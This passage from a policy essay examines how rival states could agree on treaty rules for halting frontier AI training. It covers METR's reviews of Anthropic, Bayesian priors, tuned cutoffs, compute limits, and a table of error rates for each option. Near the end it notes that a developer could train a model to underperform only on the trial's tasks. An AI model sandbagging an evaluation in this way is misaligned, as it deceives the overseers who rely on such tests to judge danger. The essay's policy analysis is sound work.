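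In November METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

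In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had triggered an international halt, two honest organizations with access to the same files could have disagreed about whether to stop.

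A company with nothing to hide might want an outsider to see everything, as a simple example shows. Suppose testers find a serious incident with 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and Green starts with a 40% probability of danger. If the company always discloses incidents, a clean record lowers Green's probability to 14%. If Green thinks the company hides half of them, a clean record lowers it only to 31%. If Green thinks the company hides them all, a clean record leaves it at 40%.

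The panel could reduce this suspicion by checking the redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see whether the missing parts mattered. Rivals may also be willing to confide in the same outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But these are American companies, which can share secrets with an American nonprofit much more easily than a Chinese company could.

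In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges dismisses METR's value more than the evidence supports, since METR's reviewers have published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked. But the point about authority is important for a treaty, because a state that could cut off the panel's access or refuse to replace its members could turn an unwelcome verdict into a deadlock. The treaty would have to keep existing members in office until both states agreed on new ones, and specify what happens to training if the panel cannot see the evidence.

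### A formula tuned by simulation

As with the whale quotas, Blue and Green could judge a formula by its performance in simulated cases without agreeing on what to believe. In the simplest version, they would halt training if the observed risk ratio exceeded a fixed cutoff. For a trial as imprecise as the one in 2025, a cutoff of 1.41 would halt 28% of harmless models and miss 28% of those that double success. The 2025 trial's observed ratio of 0.79 is below that cutoff, so training would continue.

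The states might instead decide that missed dangers are worse and should be rarer. A cutoff of about 0.91 would miss 10% of models that double success, and training would still continue. Lowering the cutoff to about 0.73 would reduce the misses to 5%, and the 2025 result would then trigger a halt. This stricter rule would also halt 69% of harmless models.

A state could game the formula by choosing the simulated cases. If Green got a case added in which a risk ratio of 1.5 was already dangerous, the cutoff would have to fall to keep the same rate of missed dangers. Blue could demand simulated trials with inflated results. After signing, either state could adopt a tuning it liked better, as Norway did when setting its whale catch limits.

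If the states deadlock, the formula keeps running until both agree to change it. That's an advantage over a body that has to reach a new verdict each time, but the formula could soon be out of date because AI models change much faster than whale populations. It also offers less protection than it does in fisheries. Managers there can lower next year's quota if this year's was too high, but the parties to a halt agreement might not get another chance after missing a danger.

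### A range of priors, or no prior at all

Blue and Green could also agree on a range of reasonable priors and act only on a verdict that every prior in the range supports. If the range runs from Blue's prior to Green's, the 2025 trial gives no verdict, because 1% and 19% are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the range includes only priors centered on risk ratios from 1 to 1.5, every prior clears the model. A state that likes the default could therefore block any other verdict by insisting that the range include one extreme prior.

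When there is no verdict, the best response may be a temporary limit on training while scientists recruit more volunteers. After the 2025 trial, about 100 more volunteers might have been enough to satisfy Green. The limit would need an end date, or Green could prolong it by delaying the trial.

The remaining option is to use only the new trial. A conventional rule that accepts 5% false alarms would let training continue after the 2025 trial, but it would miss 69% of models that double success. Blue gains from this rule and could gain more by keeping trials small. If the states instead halted training unless the data ruled out a doubling, the same trial would stop it. The states could argue for years over which outcome to measure and how many volunteers to enroll, but once they have chosen both, neither version can end in deadlock.

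The table applies each option to a trial as imprecise as the 2025 trial. Options that use a posterior have a threshold of 10%. Harmless models have a true risk ratio of 1, and dangerous models have a ratio of 2.

| Who sets the prior | Verdict on the 2025 trial | Harmless models halted | Dangerous models missed | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, and either can halt | Halt | 87% | 1% | Training stops |
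| Each state, and both must agree | Continue | 10% | 55% | Training continues |
| Joint body that splits the difference | Continue | 47% | 14% | The treaty needs a tiebreaker |
| Outside panel with the virologists' best guess | Continue | 36% | 22% | The treaty must protect appointments and access |
| Outside panel with the superforecasters' best guess | Halt | 87% | 1% | The treaty must protect appointments and access |
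| Formula tuned to make both errors equally common | Continue | 28% | 28% | The formula keeps running |
| Range from Blue's prior to Green's | None | 10%, with 76% undecided | 1%, with 54% undecided | The default applies |
| Nobody, with 5% false alarms | Continue | 5% | 69% | The new data decide |

The trial had too few successes for any choice of institution to make both errors rare. Some options differ only in where they put the cutoff, so two states that couldn't agree on a prior might be able to bargain over the error rates directly. I expect the range of priors to cause the least resentment, since neither state has to accept a verdict that its own prior contradicts, but only if the states can first agree on a temporary limit.

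### The case against any number

Many people who want to restrain AI would reject all of these options. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should halt development well before anyone trains such a system. An uplift trial can't trigger a halt that early because it needs a finished model. If the trial shows that the model is dangerous, governments have to control everyone who can run it and anyone who might train another. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this could mean monitoring even small clusters of chips and might be too difficult.

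Both papers therefore propose a limit on the computing power used for training. Inspectors can check chips and electricity use without estimating how much a model would help a terrorist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a similar aim, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button".

A numerical test of danger would also give companies a specific target. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to meet a treaty's conditions, whatever they were meant to achieve. A developer could train a model to give poor advice on the tasks in the trial and good advice on everything else. A figure such as 6% might also impress a minister who doesn't know that it comes from nine successful volunteers. On this view, political leaders should weigh all the evidence, including what doesn't fit into a formula, and take responsibility for their decision.

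But someone has to choose a limit on computing power too. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical thresholds as guesses and say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. Their choice is defensible, but it depends on a prior about how dangerous large models are, and a government with a different prior would choose a different limit.

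The limit would also need revising. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could produce a model as capable as one that would need 27 times as much computation today. They propose restricting research to prevent this, but if some of that research continued anyway, the council would have to lower the limit. The United States and China would then have to agree on how dangerous the newer models were, and either could veto the change.

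States that leave the decision to political judgment still rely on priors, but their disagreements are harder to see. According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic argued both ways over whether to raise one of the company's risk levels, but readers can't tell from a single published rating how close the argument was. If Blue and Green wrote down their priors, they would at least know whether they were arguing about the trial, the danger level or what each had believed beforehand.

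The objection about timing is harder to answer. A halt rule based on uplift trials can stop the next training run but can't undo the last one. The parties could set the danger level low enough to stop training before it produces a truly dangerous model, though this works only if capabilities improve in small steps. They could also keep a limit on computing power and use the Bayesian rule only to decide when to raise it. A dispute over the prior would then delay a larger model instead of allowing it, and Blue, which wants to train that model, would have to pay for the evidence.
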